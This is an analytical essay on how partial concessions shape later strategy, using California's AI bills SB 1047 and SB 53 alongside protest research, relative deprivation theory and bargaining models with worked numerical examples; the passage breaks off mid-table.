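# How partial policy concessions affect the strategies of AI safety advocates and AI developers

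## What a partial concession is and what can follow it

A partial concession is a law, pledge or procedural step that meets some of a group's demands but not others. California's recent AI legislation is an example. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most advanced AI models to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and could have made them liable for harm (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and protects whistleblowers (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). AI safety advocates got binding rules, though weaker ones than they had sought, and the companies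 that had fought SB 1047 avoided its stricter duties but took on new ones.

A partial concession does not always end a dispute. In Algeria in 2019, mass protests continued after President Abdelaziz Bouteflika dropped his plan for a fifth term. Much of the older research on protest treated a concession as settling the dispute. Leuschner and Hellmeier (2024), in *State Concessions and Protest Mobilization in Authoritarian Regimes*, cite an influential formal model in which protesters always give up once the government has accommodated them, and point out that such accounts cannot explain the Algerian case. In her doctoral thesis, *The Causes and Consequences of Government Concessions to Protests*, Leuschner calls concessions "merely ambiguous signals of success", because protesters cannot be certain that they have won, nor the government that its offer will satisfy anyone.

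Whether a concession is partial depends on whose demands one measures it against. Giugni (1998), in *Was It Worth the Effort?*, a review of research on what social movements achieve, warns that members of a single organisation often disagree about its goal, and therefore about whether it succeeded. SB 53 was a partial concession to advocates who had wanted SB 1047 and to any company that had wanted no state law, but a full concession to anybody who had asked only for transparency. An analyst therefore needs to write down each side's demands before looking at the outcome, because a group that quietly drops a demand will otherwise look satisfied.

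### Kinds of concession

A concession can be substantive, meaning that it changes a rule, or procedural, meaning that it changes who takes part in making the rules. The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt used these two terms in his comparison of anti-nuclear movements in four Western democracies, along with a third, structural effects, for changes to the political institutions themselves. SB 53 contains both substantive and procedural concessions. Its whistleblower protection is substantive. Its instruction that a state department take "multistakeholder input" before recommending changes to the law is procedural, because it gives outside groups a hearing but doesn't guarantee them a particular result.

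The sociologist William Gamson had drawn a similar line in his study of 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945, which Giugni describes. Gamson asked whether a group's opponents had accepted it as a legitimate spokesman and whether its beneficiaries had gained new advantages. Crossing the two questions gives four outcomes:

- full response, with both acceptance and new advantages;
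- preemption, with new advantages but no acceptance;
- co-optation, with acceptance but no new advantages;
- collapse, with neither.

Preemption and co-optation are the partial results. (Gamson's "preemption" is unrelated to federal preemption, in which a national rule displaces state laws on the same subject.) Hanspeter Kriesi adds a distinction that matters especially for companies, between gaining something new and preventing a new disadvantage. A firm that gets a bill vetoed has won a concession even though its legal position has not changed.

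Concessions also differ in whether anyone has carried them out. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with SB 1047's author that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he committed to working with the legislature on "the appropriate path forward", but he gave no date and proposed no text. SB 53 later turned part of that promise into law. De Vogel and Sun, who study protest under autocracies, define concessions as promises of future reform and note that rulers often go back on them once protest dies down. A promise is hard to believe when its maker will later have reason to break it, which is known as the commitment problem.

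Research on protest often counts both actions and statements as concessions. Leuschner and Hellmeier include four grades of government response: full accommodation of the demands, a material step that signals willingness to cooperate, a conciliatory statement, and a "neutral" response such as asking a third party to help resolve the conflict. Fewer than 2% of the protest events in their sample drew full accommodation, and neutral responses were the most common. Findings about "concessions" in these data therefore mostly concern responses much weaker than a new law. On the same scale, Newsom's veto message would rank as a conciliatory statement, and the group of experts he convened afterwards would be close to a neutral response.

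Firms as well as governments grant concessions. In 1995 Shell planned to dispose of the Brent Spar, a disused oil installation in the North Sea. Greenpeace called for a boycott, drivers avoided Shell's filling stations, particularly in Germany, and the company abandoned the plan within weeks. Giugni counts this as a significant victory for Greenpeace. Shell fully conceded the boycott's one demand, but this was a small partial concession relative to everything environmentalists wanted from the oil industry.

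The last distinction is between final concessions and those open to revision. SB 53 is open by design, because it requires the California Department of Technology to recommend updates every year. Advocates can use these regular reviews to ask for more, and companies can use them to ask for less. A concession that looks final can also be reversed. In Hong Kong in 2019, the government first postponed a bill that would have allowed extradition to mainland China, which left it free to try again, and then withdrew the bill completely. Protesters feared that the bill would come back, and Leuschner and Hellmeier report that the security law of 2020 allowed such extradition. Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argued more generally, about welfare in the United States, that governments expand relief during turmoil and usually withdraw it when the turmoil subsides.

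### What a movement can do next

Five responses cover most of what campaigns do after a partial concession, and each leaves different traces.

| Response | Meaning | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | Asking for more than before, or using costlier or more disruptive tactics | A wider bill or a longer list of demands; strikes or blockades where there had been letters |
| Moderation | Asking for less than before, or using more cooperative tactics | A narrower bill; joint drafting with officials |
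| Demobilisation | A fall in the people or resources that a campaign can bring to bear | Smaller crowds, fewer donors, staff cuts |
| Venue shift | Moving a demand to another decision-maker | Much the same proposal before Congress, a court or the voters |
| Split in the coalition | Members stop acting together because some accept the concession and others do not | Rival statements about one law; separate bills; departures from a joint campaign |

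In a split, the moderates are those who would accept the partial concession, and the radicals are those who would accept only the full demand. These terms describe bargaining positions and are not judgements of anyone's views.

Demands and tactics can move in opposite directions, so it helps to record them separately. A safety group might moderate its tactics by giving up picketing for a seat on a state advisory board, then use the seat to escalate its demands from disclosure to a licensing system. The reverse also happens, as when people go on hunger strike for one modest reform. Hong Kong's protesters mixed escalation with moderation. They first demanded only the withdrawal of the bill, and within weeks they had five demands, including an investigation of police violence and popular elections. Yet Leuschner and Hellmeier cite observers who saw "ideological restraint" in the moderate image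 the movement kept.

Demobilisation is easy to confuse with moderation, because a campaign that has run out of money will also stop using expensive and disruptive tactics. Membership, budgets and staff numbers help to tell the two apart. A group may also persist without escalating, by repeating the previous year's demand with the same methods.

The order of events matters as much as the label. *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, introduced the narrower one, SB 53, early in 2025 and then changed it to fit the report of the governor's experts. He moderated both his demands and his tactics, but he did so after the veto and before the signing. He was responding to a veto that came with a promise, so his changes cannot show how anyone reacted to SB 53 itself.

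### What a firm can do next

A regulated company faces a parallel set of choices when a law turns out milder than it feared and stricter than it wanted.

- It can comply and stop lobbying. The required documents appear on time and its political spending on the subject falls.
- It can seek to weaken the rule, through narrower definitions, later deadlines, lighter enforcement or a lawsuit.
- It can support the rule in order to burden rivals that would find compliance harder.
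- It can adopt voluntary measures that go beyond the rule. If the aim is to reduce the demand for a stricter law, this is forestalling self-regulation.
- It can seek federal preemption, and its lobbying then moves from the state capital to Washington.

Companies combine these. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, as Gluck (2024) noted in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*. When SB 53 became law, the company was cooperative in tone but also named a further goal, saying it was pleased that California had opened a path toward "harmonization with the federal government". Lima-Strong records that Anthropic, another leading developer, supported SB 53 and that Meta called it a positive step. Lima-Strong also records that trade groups that count some of these companies as members urged the governor to veto it, so the companies' own statements don't show what their associations do.

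Motives are even harder to infer from public positions. A company may endorse a rule because it agrees with it, because it already does what the rule requires, or because a competitor does not comply. Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz objected that SB 53 risked squeezing out start-ups and entrenching the biggest players. That is the effect one would expect if large firms had backed the rule to burden small ones. However, the law sets the threshold for "large" developers at $500 million in annual revenue. To show that big companies supported it for this reason, a critic would need internal documents or evidence that it imposes costs on smaller firms.

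### Why before-and-after comparison misleads

Researchers can study the effects of concessions by comparing campaigns before and after they receive one, or by comparing campaigns that received one with campaigns that did not. Leuschner and Hellmeier make the second kind of comparison and find that protests without a concession last two days on average, while protests with one last almost seven. They stress that sustained protests are more likely to draw a concession in the first place, so the difference doesn't show how much longer a concession makes a protest last.

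The strength that wins a movement a concession also keeps the movement going, which creates a selection problem. *Dynamics of political protests* (Klein and Regan, 2018) explains a government's response by the cost of granting the demand and the cost of the disruption if it refuses. The blog Political Violence at a Glance reports the resulting prediction that a government accommodates protesters 17% of the time when disruption costs are at their maximum and 3% of the time when they are at their minimum.

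A small calculation shows how much this alone can mislead. Suppose governments concede at those two rates, to 17 of 100 highly disruptive campaigns and 3 of 100 barely disruptive ones. Suppose also, for illustration, that 80% of the disruptive campaigns and 20% of the others continue whatever the government does. Of the 20 campaigns that won a concession, about 14 continue, or 71%. Of the 180 that won nothing, about 86 continue, or 48%. Concessions would seem to prolong protest, even though they have no effect in this example.

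The bias can also run the other way. In a study of 814 protest announcements in Nepal between 2007 and 2010, Vüllers and Schwarz (2018) found that the government conceded more readily to threatening tactics, but also to minimal demands. A campaign that asks for little is easier to satisfy and may well end sooner, which would make concessions look more calming than they are. Similarly, if governments give in when a protest is at its peak, turnout will probably fall afterwards with or without the concession.

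Expectations make cause and effect even harder to separate, since a protest may grow before a concession partly because people sense that the government is about to yield.

Outside events affect both sides at once. In Leipzig, a demonstration in January 1989 drew no more than 200 people, but the Monday marches later that year drew between 110,000 and 450,000. Giugni points to Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms in the Soviet Union and the cracks in the alliance of Communist states as causes of both the size of the crowds and the weakness of the regimes. An accident involving an AI system could likewise make legislators more willing to pass a law and advocates more willing to demand a stronger one. Even the Brent Spar case is less clear than it seems, because a politician or some other third party may have helped to change Shell's mind.

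Researchers' choice of cases adds another selection effect. Kolb observes in *Protest and Opportunities* that they prefer to study strong or successful movements. Comparisons of anti-nuclear campaigns, for example, include France, Germany and the United States far more often than Belgium or Canada, where mobilisation was weak. These problems also apply to companies. A firm with a large lobbying staff is more likely both to get a bill watered down and to keep lobbying afterwards, so the concession need not have caused the later lobbying.

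### What each kind of evidence can contribute

Formal models show which assumptions lead to which response. De Vogel and Sun, for instance, derive demobilisation from a difference between protesters who value a promise and those who value only an implemented reform. Such a model can show that a mechanism is coherent, but not how often it operates.

Large datasets of protest events show what usually follows a concession, and in what order. But their categories are coarse, and the periods studied can be short. The main analysis by Leuschner and Hellmeier covers 18 autocracies and looks one week ahead, so it would count a concession as mobilising even if protest rose for a month and the conflict was then settled for a decade.

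Natural experiments address the selection problem more directly by using a near-random event that changes one side's situation and affects the outcome in no other way. Butcher and Pinckney (2022), in *Friday on my mind*, used Fridays in this way to study whether bigger protests win more concessions. They studied the effect of protest on concessions rather than the reverse, but the method also applies wherever an accident of timing or a narrow vote decides who gets a concession.

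In a survey experiment, the researcher assigns the scenario, which removes the selection. Leuschner described protests to more than 1,000 local politicians in Belgium and more than 1,100 in Sweden and asked how they would respond, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Demonstrations can bring political results*. Their answers may differ from what they would do when faced with a real protest. To learn how a concession changes a movement, researchers have to ask its members similar questions.

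Case histories provide details that quantitative data omit, such as who knew what, which demand came first, and why a coalition broke. Kolb argues that a correlation between a movement's activity and a political change explains little until someone has traced the steps between them. The same is true of a concession and a movement's next move, and the steps between those can often be found only in letters, drafts and minutes.

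## Relative deprivation and rising expectations

A concession can make people more discontented if it raises their expectations more than it improves their situation. Alexis de Tocqueville made an early version of this argument in *The Old Regime and the Revolution* (1856), his study of the causes of the French Revolution. *Concessions and Information Cascades in Autocracies* (Kishishita, Takagi and Tung, 2019) builds a formal model of the argument after quoting its best-known line: "The most dangerous moment for a bad government is when it begins to reform."

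### Tocqueville on reform

Tocqueville tried to explain why the French Revolution came during the most prosperous reign of the old monarchy. He argued that people endure a burden while they think it inevitable and find it unbearable once they can imagine being rid of it. Removing some abuses therefore makes the remaining ones more conspicuous. The royal debt was one of his examples. Earlier kings had also paid their creditors late, and there had been worse abuses in the crown's finances. But by 1789 far more people had lent the government money or worked for it under contract, so the same conduct angered many more people.

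He also blamed the reformers' language. In 1776 the king abolished the corvée, the unpaid labour that peasants owed on the roads, and his ordinance explained that the poor had been working for the benefit of the rich. The government restored the corvée a few months later, so the peasants had to return to work that the king himself had called unjust. In 1788 several provincial assemblies asked the peasants of each parish who was exempt from tax, and how much those people would owe if everyone paid equally.

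This account predicts that a partial concession will lead to escalation, particularly when a government admits a grievance and then does little about it. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 partly fits this description, since he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe but rejected the bill anyway. However, Tocqueville was explaining a case he already knew had ended in revolution. Kishishita and colleagues mention England, which extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884 and left many people out each time. Pressure for a wider vote continued, but no revolution followed.

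### Comparisons with other people

Relative deprivation is the resentful judgement that one has less than one deserves, compared with others, the past or what one expected. The sociologist Samuel Stouffer introduced the term in 1949 to explain a puzzling result in surveys of American soldiers. Men in the air corps were more frustrated about promotion than military policemen, although the air corps promoted much faster. Stouffer reasoned that soldiers compared themselves with others in their own branch, and an airman still waiting for promotion knew many similar men who had already been promoted.

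Pettigrew (2015), in *Samuel Stouffer and Relative Deprivation*, breaks the concept into three steps. People compare themselves or their group with somebody, conclude that they are worse off, and resent this as unfair. Relative deprivation requires all three, so a group that knows it has less than another but believes it deserves less does not experience it.

The airmen's frustration suggests that concessions benefiting only some members of a group may frustrate the rest, who can now compare themselves with similar people who did better.

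In 1966 W. G. Runciman distinguished egoistic relative deprivation, in which people feel worse off as individuals, from fraternal relative deprivation, in which they feel that their group is worse off. Egoistic deprivation should lead to individual responses such as working harder or stealing, and fraternal deprivation to collective ones such as protest. A concession may therefore relieve one form but not the other. If a government gives a campaign's leader a well-paid advisory post, the leader's personal grievance may disappear while the members still think that officials ignore people like them. Runciman's distinction would then predict that the members keep protesting and perhaps split from their leader.

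### Comparisons over time

James Davies proposed in 1962 that revolutions are most likely when a short, sharp reversal follows a long period of economic and social improvement. On a graph, the rise and sudden fall look like a J lying on its side. *The J-Curve Theory and the Black Urban Riots* describes the theory as an attempt to reconcile two explanations that Davies saw as opposites. Marx had expected growing misery to lead to revolution, while Tocqueville had found that revolution came after growing prosperity. Davies's cases included the Russian revolution of 1917 and the Egyptian revolution of 1952.

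Suppose a group's position improves from 40 to 50, then 60, then 70, and its members come to expect ten more each year. If the next year brings 60, they are 20 short of the 80 they expected, even though they have 50% more than at the start. On this theory, a partial win gives campaigners more to lose, but it leads to unrest only if a setback follows, such as officials failing to enforce the new law or a court striking it down.

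Ted Gurr's *Why Men Rebel* (1970) covers a wider range of cases. Gurr defined relative deprivation as a perceived gap between value expectations, meaning what people believe they are entitled to, and value capabilities, meaning what they think they can get and keep. The wider the gap, and the more people feel it, the greater the potential for political violence. The gap can open in three ways:

- Decremental deprivation: expectations stay the same while capabilities fall.
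- Aspirational deprivation: expectations rise while capabilities stay the same.
- Progressive deprivation: both rise together, and then capabilities fall behind, as in Davies's curve.

A partial concession doesn't fit any of these exactly, because it raises capabilities and may also raise expectations. Its effect depends on which rises more, so Gurr's theory makes no general prediction about partial wins.

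### A worked example

Suppose a group believes it is entitled to 100 units of something and has 40, a gap of 60 units, or 60% of its expectations. A concession then raises what it has to 60. The table shows the gap after the concession for different levels of expectation.

| Group expects | Group has | Gap | Gap as a share of expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (before the concession) | 40 | 60 | 60% |
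| 100 | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| 120 | 60 | 60 | 50% |
| 140 | 60 | 80 | 57% |
| 150 | 60 | 90 | 60% |
| 180 | 60 | 120 | 67% |

If expectations stay at 100, the gap shrinks on both measures and the group should be calmer. If expectations jump to 180, the gap doubles from 60 to 120 and grows from 60% to 67% of expectations. The group is then more deprived than before, even though it has 50% more.

The gap in units grows if expectations rise by more than the concession, here 20 units. The gap as a share grows only if expectations rise by a larger percentage than what the group has, here 50%. If the new expectation is between 120 and 150, the gap grows in units but shrinks as a share, so a researcher has to choose one measure before looking at what the group did next. The starting point also matters, because a group that began with 80 would have gained only 25% from the same 20 units, and any expectation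 above 125 would have widened its gap as a share.

*A Meta-Analytic Critique of Relative Deprivation* (Smith, Pettigrew and colleagues, 2012) describes a model by Robert Folger in which people resent their situation when they can imagine a better outcome, can imagine a more legitimate procedure that would produce it, and think things are unlikely to improve soon. A concession can increase resentment by showing that change is possible, which makes better outcomes easier to imagine. But it may also reduce resentment by suggesting that more concessions are coming. The yearly review in SB 53 could reduce resentment in this way for as long as advocates believe that the reviews will lead to further change.

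"Expectations" here means what people think they should have, not what they predict they will get. When a researcher asked employees of a manufacturing company to draw up one pay plan that they expected and another that they considered just, the two plans differed significantly. Campaigners may predict a weak law and still feel entitled to a strong one. Feather, in *Analyzing relative deprivation in relation to deservingness, entitlement and resentment*, also proposes that the theory pay closer attention to what people think they deserve. A concession that only made campaigners more optimistic would therefore not widen the gap between what they have and what they think they should have.

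### What the meta-analysis found

Smith and colleagues collected research up to January 2010 to find out how well relative deprivation predicts what people do. They found more than 860 studies and kept 210, which covered 293 independent samples and 186,073 respondents. About 300 of the discarded studies inferred deprivation from measures such as national income or respondents' education instead of asking people whether they felt deprived.

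The average correlation between relative deprivation and all the outcomes was .14 across the samples, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For collective behaviour it was .148, from 99 tests, which accounts for about 2% of the differences between people. "Collective behaviour" included strikes and riots, but also willingness to sign a petition and approval of political violence, which require much less of people than attending a protest.

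Better measures gave stronger results. Across all outcomes, questions about feelings or unfairness had an average correlation of .165, against .116 for questions only about how large a difference people saw. Tests that matched the level of the comparison to the level of the outcome, for example by using group deprivation to predict protest, averaged .166, against .113 for tests that mixed the levels. Tests that matched the levels, asked about feelings or unfairness, and used reliable measures averaged .23. Pettigrew gives almost the same figure, .234, for the 18 such tests of collective behaviour, which accounts for about 5% of the differences between people.

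For collective behaviour, though, asking about feelings made almost no difference by itself (the correlation was .14 with such questions and .15 without them). The comparison between groups seems to matter more, as Runciman's theory would predict. In a survey of university faculty, those who were angry that their university paid its faculty less than comparable universities did were more willing to protest (a correlation of .33), while those who were angry about their own pay reported more stress (.38).

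Most of this evidence comes from surveys that questioned people once, so it can't establish whether people felt deprived before they protested. People may join a protest and learn there that they are deprived. Of the 210 studies, twelve followed people over time and three were experiments. The tests over time gave about the same average result as the others, which is mildly reassuring.

A bigger limitation is that the meta-analysis did not examine whether concessions raise expectations, which is the first half of the argument. It supports only the second half, finding a modest link between feeling deprived and acting collectively. Smith and colleagues add that nobody had yet properly tested Gurr's three forms of deprivation, the part of the theory that deals with change over time.

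Smith and colleagues also cite a 2008 meta-analysis of 65 studies, by van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears, which found an average correlation of .34 between collective action and a sense of injustice that involved no comparison. Tests of relative deprivation that combined feelings, matched levels and reliable measures averaged .23, but nine projects that asked people directly whether a comparison made them angry or resentful also averaged .34. Smith and colleagues add that leaving out the comparison would lose what makes the concept useful, since comparisons help to explain why people who are badly off often feel no injustice and people who are well off often do. This matters for a study of concessions, because a concession may change what people compare themselves with.

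Later studies have examined what strengthens or weakens the effect. Osborne and Sibley, whose New Zealand experiments Pettigrew describes, found that deprivation had less influence on political mobilisation among people who tended to see the existing system as fair. *Cultural Values Moderate the Impact of Relative Deprivation*, a multi-country study by Smith, Ryan and colleagues, found that the effect also varies with cultural values. A concession that widened the gap equally in two countries might therefore cause protest in only one.

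### Resentment is common and protest is rare

The best-known objection comes from resource mobilisation theory, which John McCarthy and Mayer Zald set out in 1977. Most societies always contain many resentful people, few of whom ever protest, so resentment can't explain why a movement appears when it does. Resource mobilisation theorists look instead at money, organisation, leadership and allies.

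This gives a different forecast for partial wins. A law would strengthen the advocates' campaign if it gave them a budget and regular access to officials, and weaken it if it convinced donors that the problem was solved, whether the advocates were pleased or angry about the law.

Pettigrew agrees that writers in the 1960s went too far in claiming that relative deprivation alone could explain protest movements, and that they ignored the social conditions in which movements form. But he argues that critics were wrong to give it virtually no role, and he points to newer statistical models that combine deprivation with mobilisation and group identity. The critics' objection works best if resentment stays roughly constant, but Tocqueville and Davies were both describing times when it changed.

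Some of the evidence fits both relative deprivation theory and resource mobilisation theory. In disadvantaged groups, the better-off members are often the ones who protest. Pettigrew's explanation is that they have more contact with advantaged people and so make more comparisons. They probably also have more money, education and free time, which resource mobilisation theory would emphasise.

The sociologist Robin Williams tried to combine the two approaches in 1975. He suggested that deprivation contributes most to sustained protest under four conditions:

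- the group feels deprived collectively, especially of prestige and political power;
- the deprivation comes suddenly;
- the group is large and united and has recently gained economic and political power;
- the authorities have shown weakness, indecision or disunity, or have encouraged dissent.

A partial concession could help create the last two conditions by giving a movement some power and making the government look weak. It would help a small group that remained poor and divided much less.

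### The French test

In 1972 David Snyder and Charles Tilly tested Davies's theory on collective violence in France between 1830 and 1960. The theory predicts that violence rises when a period of improvement reverses, but they found no such pattern. J. L. Thompson later compared unemployment with deaths from political violence in Northern Ireland between 1922 and 1985 and also found no relationship.

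Pettigrew answers that economic statistics don't measure what individuals feel. Inferring individual feelings from national totals is an ecological fallacy, like inferring how a particular person voted from the result in their district. Davies himself had regretted having to use crude figures such as strikes and employment rates instead of interviews. He published a rejoinder to Snyder and Tilly in 1974.

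The reply works better for Stouffer's idea than for the J-curve. Davies made a claim about when revolutions happen in whole countries, so a long national record is a reasonable way to test it. Anyone who rejects national statistics as evidence against the theory must also reject them as evidence for it. Gurr relied on such data too, measuring economic deprivation through trade, the cost of living and news reports of crop failures. Smith and colleagues excluded 23 tests of this kind, which they found had an average correlation of .51. That is far higher than any correlation in the individual data, but it can't show that the people who felt deprived were the ones who acted.

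### Measuring expectations separately

The theory of rising expectations can't be tested unless somebody measures expectations separately from protest. Otherwise, any protest after a concession can be explained by saying that expectations rose, and an end to protest by saying that they stayed the same. Davies's curve has a similar problem, because a historian who knows the date of a revolution can usually find a period of improvement followed by a setback just before the revolution.

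The difficulty goes back to Stouffer, who inferred soldiers' relative deprivation afterwards from their answers to other questions, without having asked about it directly. Later researchers devised hundreds of different measures. In a popular one, people place themselves on a ladder that runs from the worst possible life to the best. Smith and colleagues object that this measures how far people are from what they would like, and leaves out what they think they deserve.

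Separate measurement is possible, as the two pay plans show. To study a concession, a researcher would have to ask the same people before and after it what they thought they were owed, what they believed they had, and whether they resented the difference. Only then would the researcher look at who kept protesting. The earlier answers are essential because people may later misremember what they had wanted.

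### Campaigning for others or against a future harm

The standard theory of relative deprivation is about people who feel that they or their group have less than they deserve. Many campaigners don't fit this description. They may campaign for the rights of a group they don't belong to, or against a danger that hasn't yet harmed anybody.

Researchers have studied resentment on behalf of others. Tougas and Veilleux, for instance, asked men how large they thought the gaps between men and women in pay, hiring and promotion were, and how dissatisfied they felt about those gaps. But Smith and colleagues left such measures out of their meta-analysis, so its correlations do not show how strongly this kind of resentment predicts action.

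Relative deprivation is hard to apply to AI safety advocates because the harm they most want to prevent would fall on everyone, including themselves and the staff of AI companies. They have no better-off group to compare themselves with in this respect. They might still feel deprived of political influence if they think officials listen more to the companies, which would be ordinary group deprivation. A law that gave them a chance to be heard could relieve that grievance without making AI safer.

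Advocates' demands may also depend less on comparison than the theory assumes. An advocate who believes that only a licensing system would prevent a disaster may ask for one both before and after a disclosure law passes, without feeling entitled to anything more. If the advocate then adopts more disruptive tactics because AI has become more capable, an observer could easily mistake this for rising expectations. The theory is even harder to apply to AI companies, because relative deprivation is an individual feeling. A chief executive may resent a new law, but a survey of employees' resentment would not show why the company challenged it in court.

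## Bargaining models of concession and response

Bargaining models apply to companies and governments as easily as to individuals, because they do not depend on anyone feeling resentment. In these models, each side wants something, has beliefs about the other side, and chooses the option it expects to turn out best.

In some models, a partial concession encourages a movement to ask for more, and in others it breaks the movement up or persuades it to settle. The calculations below use invented numbers to show how each prediction arises.

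### When a concession suggests weakness

Protesters often don't know how long a government could hold out against them. Suppose some governments are weak, meaning they can't sustain a long conflict, and the rest are strong. Weak governments have more reason to concede, so a concession is evidence of weakness. Protesters who thought a further campaign was hopeless may now think it is worth trying.

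Suppose that 30% of governments are weak, that weak governments concede 80% of the time, and that strong ones concede 20% of the time. Out of 100 governments, 24 of the 30 weak ones and 14 of the 70 strong ones will concede. Since 24 of these 38 concessions come from weak governments, a concession raises the probability that a government is weak from 30% to about 63%. A refusal lowers it to about 10%, because only 6 of the 62 governments that refuse are weak.

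Suppose that the protesters would use 1 unit of their resources on another campaign, which would win them 2 units from a weak government and nothing from a strong one. The campaign is worthwhile if the government is more than 50% likely to be weak, so the protesters would stay at home before a concession, at 30%, but escalate after one, at 63%. If strong governments conceded 60% of the time instead of 20%, a concession would raise the probability of weakness only to 36%, and the protesters would still stay at home. The model therefore predicts escalation only if strong governments seldom concede.

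A government that expects a concession to encourage further demands has a reason to refuse it. In a model published by Acemoglu and Robinson in 2000, as described by Kishishita and colleagues, a rich elite decides whether to give poor people the vote. If the poor don't know how strong the elite is, giving the vote to some of them looks like weakness and encourages more radical demands, so the elite often has to choose between repression and full democracy. A partial extension can work if the poor know the elite's strength. *So You Say You Want a Revolution* (Ginkel and Smith, 1999) models a repressive government, career dissidents and the people who might join them, and finds that governments rarely offer concessions. A fear of looking weak would help explain this.

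If governments avoid concessions that would make them look weak, the historical record will mostly contain concessions they considered safe. Researchers who rely on that record will underestimate how often the avoided concessions would have led to escalation.

In Kishishita and colleagues' own model, by contrast, the dictator knows no more than the citizens about how widespread discontent is, so the citizens learn nothing about it from a concession. Two citizens decide in turn whether to revolt, and a revolution succeeds only if both do. Each has a private and unreliable impression of how bad the regime is. A concession to the first citizen makes her less willing to revolt, so she revolts only if she thinks the regime is very bad. If she does revolt, the second citizen concludes that the regime is worse than he thought and becomes more willing to join her.

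In the model, the regime is equally likely to be good, with a value of 0, or bad, with a value of 1, and each citizen's impression is the true value plus a random error from a standard normal distribution. For a rough calculation, suppose the first citizen revolts whenever her impression is above 0.5. She then revolts half the time, and anyone who sees her revolt should raise their estimate of the probability that the regime is bad from 50% to 69%. If a concession raises her threshold to 1.5, she revolts only 19% of the time, but her revolt is stronger evidence and should raise that estimate to 82%.

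This applies only to concessions that benefit the first citizen. Benefits for the second make both less willing to revolt, so a dictator takes a greater risk by rewarding only the people most likely to act first. Kishishita and colleagues illustrate the argument with China's Qing dynasty, which collapsed a few years after the Empress Dowager Cixi ordered the drafting of a constitution in 1906. But the older idea that the reforms made the court look weak could also explain the collapse.

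### Why promises are hard to believe

The commitment problem arises because a party often has less reason to keep a promise once the other side has acted on it. For example, if a government promises a reform and the protesters go home, it no longer faces the disruption that made the reform worthwhile. Protesters who foresee this may refuse to go home, even if both sides would prefer the reform to a longer conflict.

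Suppose a reform would reduce a government's payoff by 6 units, and each protester who returned to the streets after a broken promise would reduce it by 0.1 units. If 60 people would return, the government does equally well by keeping or breaking its promise. If fewer would return, it does better by breaking the promise, whether or not it was sincere when it made it.

Leuschner and Hellmeier give this as one reason why they expect concessions to rarely demobilise opposition movements under autocracy. Autocrats usually can't commit credibly, and they are seldom willing or able to satisfy demands that keep changing. However, *Buying Time*, a preprint on unpopular economic reforms in authoritarian regimes, describes governments that withdraw a policy, wait for protesters to demobilise, and then reintroduce it. This works only if people either believe the withdrawal is permanent or find it hard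 to assemble again.

A government can make its promises more credible by passing a law or by giving an independent body the power to enforce it, but someone still has to carry out the law. In Finkel and Gehlbach's (2018) model, the local officials who implement a reform benefit from the existing arrangements. The reform reduces grievances to the extent that it improves people's lives, but it also raises their expectations. If the state is weak and local officials do most of the implementing, a more ambitious reform wins larger concessions from local elites but still makes rebellion more likely. The model makes Tocqueville's argument more specific, because reform is dangerous in it when a government announces more than it can make its officials deliver.

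Movements also have a commitment problem. A government or company may concede something hoping to end a dispute, but the movement's leaders can't bind members who disagree with them, let alone people who start a new campaign five years later. A government or company that expects the demands to continue whatever it gives has less reason to give anything.

### How a promise can divide a movement

De Vogel and Sun, in *Concessions and Protest Demobilization*, explain how promises that autocrats often break can still send protesters home. They drop the assumption that all protesters want the same thing, and assume instead that:

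- moderates get some symbolic value from the promise itself;
- radicals value only a reform that the ruler has actually implemented;
- only a large protest, which needs members of both groups, can stop the ruler from breaking the promise.

After the promise, some moderates leave because they have already received something they value. Turnout falls, the remaining protesters become less able to enforce the promise, and radicals then leave as well.

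Suppose a movement has 50 moderates and 50 radicals, and that 60 protesters are again needed to stop the government from breaking its promise. If 45 moderates go home, the remaining 55 people are too few to enforce the promise, so they gain nothing by staying and leave too. If distrust keeps all but 20 of the moderates in place, 80 protesters remain and the protest survives. The protest collapses if more than 40 people leave, so a small change in trust can decide whether it continues. No promise could break up a movement with 60 radicals in this way.

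The radicals in this example go home even though their opinion of the promise has not improved. Someone who looked only at the size of the crowd might wrongly conclude that the concession had satisfied everyone.

De Vogel and Sun also conclude that even highly repressive rulers may make concessions, because concessions and repression demobilise people through different mechanisms. They add that concessions become less effective as moderates lose trust in the ruler, so if a ruler keeps breaking promises, each new promise should send fewer people home. Their example is Morocco's February 20 movement of 2011. Badran, in *Killing contention*, likewise found that reforms and limited repression divided the movement.

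People may also leave a protest for reasons unrelated to trust. *Persistent Protests* (Correa, 2022) models a protest in which everyone wants the same policy but some people give up more by taking part, for example because they lose more pay. If the protest succeeds, participants get a personal reward that grows with the time they have spent in it. The crowd grows while the government ignores it. When the crowd peaks, the government may concede. If it doesn't, people gradually drop out, though the government could still concede at any moment. Those who give up the most by protesting join last and leave first.

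In both models, some people leave before others. In De Vogel and Sun's model, moderates leave first because they value the promise. In Correa's, the people who find it hardest to stay leave first, and their views may be no more moderate than anyone else's. A researcher could distinguish the two explanations by asking people who had left whether they did so because they trusted the government or because they needed to get back to work. Correa's model can't show what happens after a partial win, because any concession in it meets the demand in full and ends the protest.

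### Accepting a part or holding out for the whole

A movement that believes an offer still has to decide whether to take it. Suppose a partial law is worth 0.4 of the full demand. If the movement refuses, it has a 50% chance of getting everything and otherwise gets nothing, so refusing is worth 0.5 on average. If it accepts, it gets 0.4 for certain and has a probability *p* of later winning the remaining 0.6, so accepting is worth 0.4 + 0.6*p* on average. Accepting is better if *p* is above one in six, or about 17%.

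More generally, let *a* be the value of the partial law and *q* the chance of winning everything after a refusal. Accepting is better if *p*, the chance of winning the rest later, is greater than (*q* − *a*) / (1 − *a*). The table gives this minimum for several values.

| Value of the partial law | 30% chance of everything after refusing | 50% chance | 70% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12.5% | 37.5% | 62.5% |
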